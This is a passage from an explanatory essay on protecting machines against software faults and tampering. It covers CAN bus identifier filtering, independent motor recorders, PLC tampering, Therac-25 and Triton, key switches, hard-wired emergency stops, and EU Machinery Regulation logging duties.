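The transceiver also monitors the bus for messages with an identifier that belongs to its own unit. If its unit didn't send one of these messages, another device must be impersonating the unit, and the transceiver spoils that message too. This works even if the manufacturer has no control over the impostor, which could be a device that somebody has plugged into the diagnostic socket.

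| Message on the bus | Result |
|---|---|
| Radio sends a station name | Passes |
| Radio sends a brake request | The radio's transceiver blocks it |
| Plugged-in device sends a brake request | The transceiver of the unit that owns the identifier spoils it, if that unit is on and has this type of transceiver |
| Speed unit reports 30 km/h while the car travels at 100 | Passes |

The last row shows a case the filter misses. The speed unit is allowed to send its identifier, and the filter doesn't check the value that follows. If that value is falsely low, a steering unit that permits large automatic movements only at low speed might permit one on a motorway. The receiving unit has to detect the false value itself, for example by comparing the reported speed with the speeds of the engine and the other wheels.

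A permitted message can also do harm by arriving too often. At 500,000 bits a second, a message with eight bytes of data occupies the bus for about 0.22 ms, so roughly 4,500 a second fill it. The TJA115x chips can limit how much a unit sends. A unit that needs 100 messages a second uses 2.2% of the bus, and a limit a little above that would leave room for the other units.

This protection depends on who can change the list. If the radio's processor can rewrite it, an attacker who controls the radio can add the brake request. The manufacturer therefore has to lock the settings before the car leaves the factory and keep a record of any workshop that may unlock them.

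### Recording what the motor did

The wire is also a good place to keep a record, as the servo example showed. For a robot joint, a recorder can measure the motor's current and the position of the shaft as well. Current indicates roughly how much torque the motor produces. Position shows where the joint went, though not what moved it. Suppose the software log contains one command, to move from 60 to 90 degrees:

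| Signal to the drive | Motor current | Measured position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | Normal | 90 degrees | The joint carried out the command |
| As logged | High | 60 degrees | Something blocked the joint |
| As logged | Near zero | 60 degrees | STO was active, or a cable or part failed |
| Different | Normal | 120 degrees | A command came by another route, or software changed it |
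| As logged | Near zero | 120 degrees | Somebody pushed the arm, or gravity moved it |

An investigator can't distinguish between these cases using only the software log, but still needs it to find out which program gave the command.

A cheap memory card could hold several weeks of recordings. At a thousand samples a second, with eight bytes per sample to cover time, current and position, one joint produces 691 MB a day and a seven-joint arm produces 4.8 GB. The recorder needs its own connection to the sensors. If it reads the position from the drive's software over the network, that software can supply a false value.

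A controller's record of its own outputs has a similar weakness. A programmable logic controller, the usual computer for factory machinery, can record a state for an output pin that differs from the pin's real state. *Ghost in the PLC vs GhostBuster* (2017) presents a way to detect the tampering that causes this mismatch. An auditor can also compare the controller's record with readings from a second device that measures the voltage on the outgoing wire.

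Sensors that measure the physical output can be wrong too. In the first Tyler accident, the Therac-25's console showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and Leveson and Turner give later estimates of the actual dose as 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The beam was so concentrated that it overwhelmed the detectors, which gave a low reading. A sensor for investigating accidents therefore has to measure the levels a failure can produce, which may be a hundred times normal.

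### Safety controllers are computers too

A critic can object that these measures move the problem to another device. The relay that controls an STO input is often a programmable safety controller with its own software, network connection and maintenance port. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson complained in *The Therac-25* that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

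In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had used to alter the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

Many safety controllers have a *key switch* with positions for running and programming. With the key in the running position, the controller should reject new programs. This works only if staff turn the key back and remove it after maintenance, so the controller should raise an alarm when the key stays in the programming position. Buyers should also ask whether the switch physically blocks programming or the controller's software merely reads its position, since an attacker who controls that software could make it ignore the switch.

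A *one-way link* lets a safety controller send its status to the plant's network but receive nothing from it. One common form is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Operators can watch the controller from their desks but have to walk to it to change its program. This seems a minor inconvenience if the controller needs a new program only once a year.

The strongest remedy for a simple rule is a circuit with a fixed function and no program at all. An emergency stop button can open the STO circuit directly through its contacts. If the builder wires the button and the safety controller in series, the motor runs only while both permit it:

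| Button | Safety controller | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Permits | Can run |
| Not pressed | Refuses | No torque |
| Pressed | Permits, even wrongly | No torque |
| Pressed | Refuses | No torque |

An attacker who controls the safety controller can then stop the machine without cause, or keep it running when a light sensor detects a person, but cannot prevent the button from working. A fixed circuit can also detect that a shaft is turning too fast or a tank is too full, but it can't recognise a person in a camera image. Builders will keep using software for that, and should back it up with fixed limits wherever a simple measurement can show danger.

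These circuits still need physical protection, because someone with a screwdriver and a short piece of wire can bridge a contact. If the machine's owner wants to cheat, the wiring would need something like the sealed enclosures proposed for AI accelerators. In an ordinary factory, a locked cabinet and the regular test that the drive's manual requires will prevent or reveal most bridges.

### Intervention records under EU law

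Manufacturers who sell machines in the European Union will soon have to build in some records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its safety requirements include these:

| What the machine must record | For how long |
|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration | No period given |
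| Evidence of any intervention in hardware that gives access to software critical for compliance | No period given |
| Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, on machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" | One year after collection |

The first two rows cover both legitimate and illegitimate interventions, so a technician's ordinary visit has to leave evidence too. A debug port that can replace the safety software seems to fall under the second row. Arm's scheme for unlocking such a port doesn't require the chip to record the unlock, so a manufacturer who uses the scheme will probably have to add a way to record it.

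The Regulation doesn't require a log of every command to a motor. Its definitions don't include "intervention", and a single write to a motor's register through a debug port doesn't change the installed software or, arguably, its configuration. A recorder on the motor would record that write, but the text doesn't clearly require one.

The Regulation's requirements for stopping come close to describing STO. Once a machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators concerned must be off. If the work requires the supply to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. The Regulation does not cover cars or machines designed for military or police use.

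In January 2026, a group of industry associations asked the European Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's sections on intervention records and the five-year log (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026). They wanted these sections to apply from 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start, because the technical standards explaining how to comply would not be ready until late 2026. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed any delay.

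The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the law treats AI in machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, writing in August, and a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment both still give 20 January 2027 as the date the Machinery Regulation itself takes effect, so manufacturers should plan for that date.

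Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves a gap, using the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes in time, but no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The one-year record of safety decisions may not close this gap, because it applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour, and it is unclear whether that includes a network that stops learning before the forklift leaves the factory. The Regulation also makes the record available only to a national authority that submits a reasoned request, and gives the driver and the workers' safety representative no right to read it.
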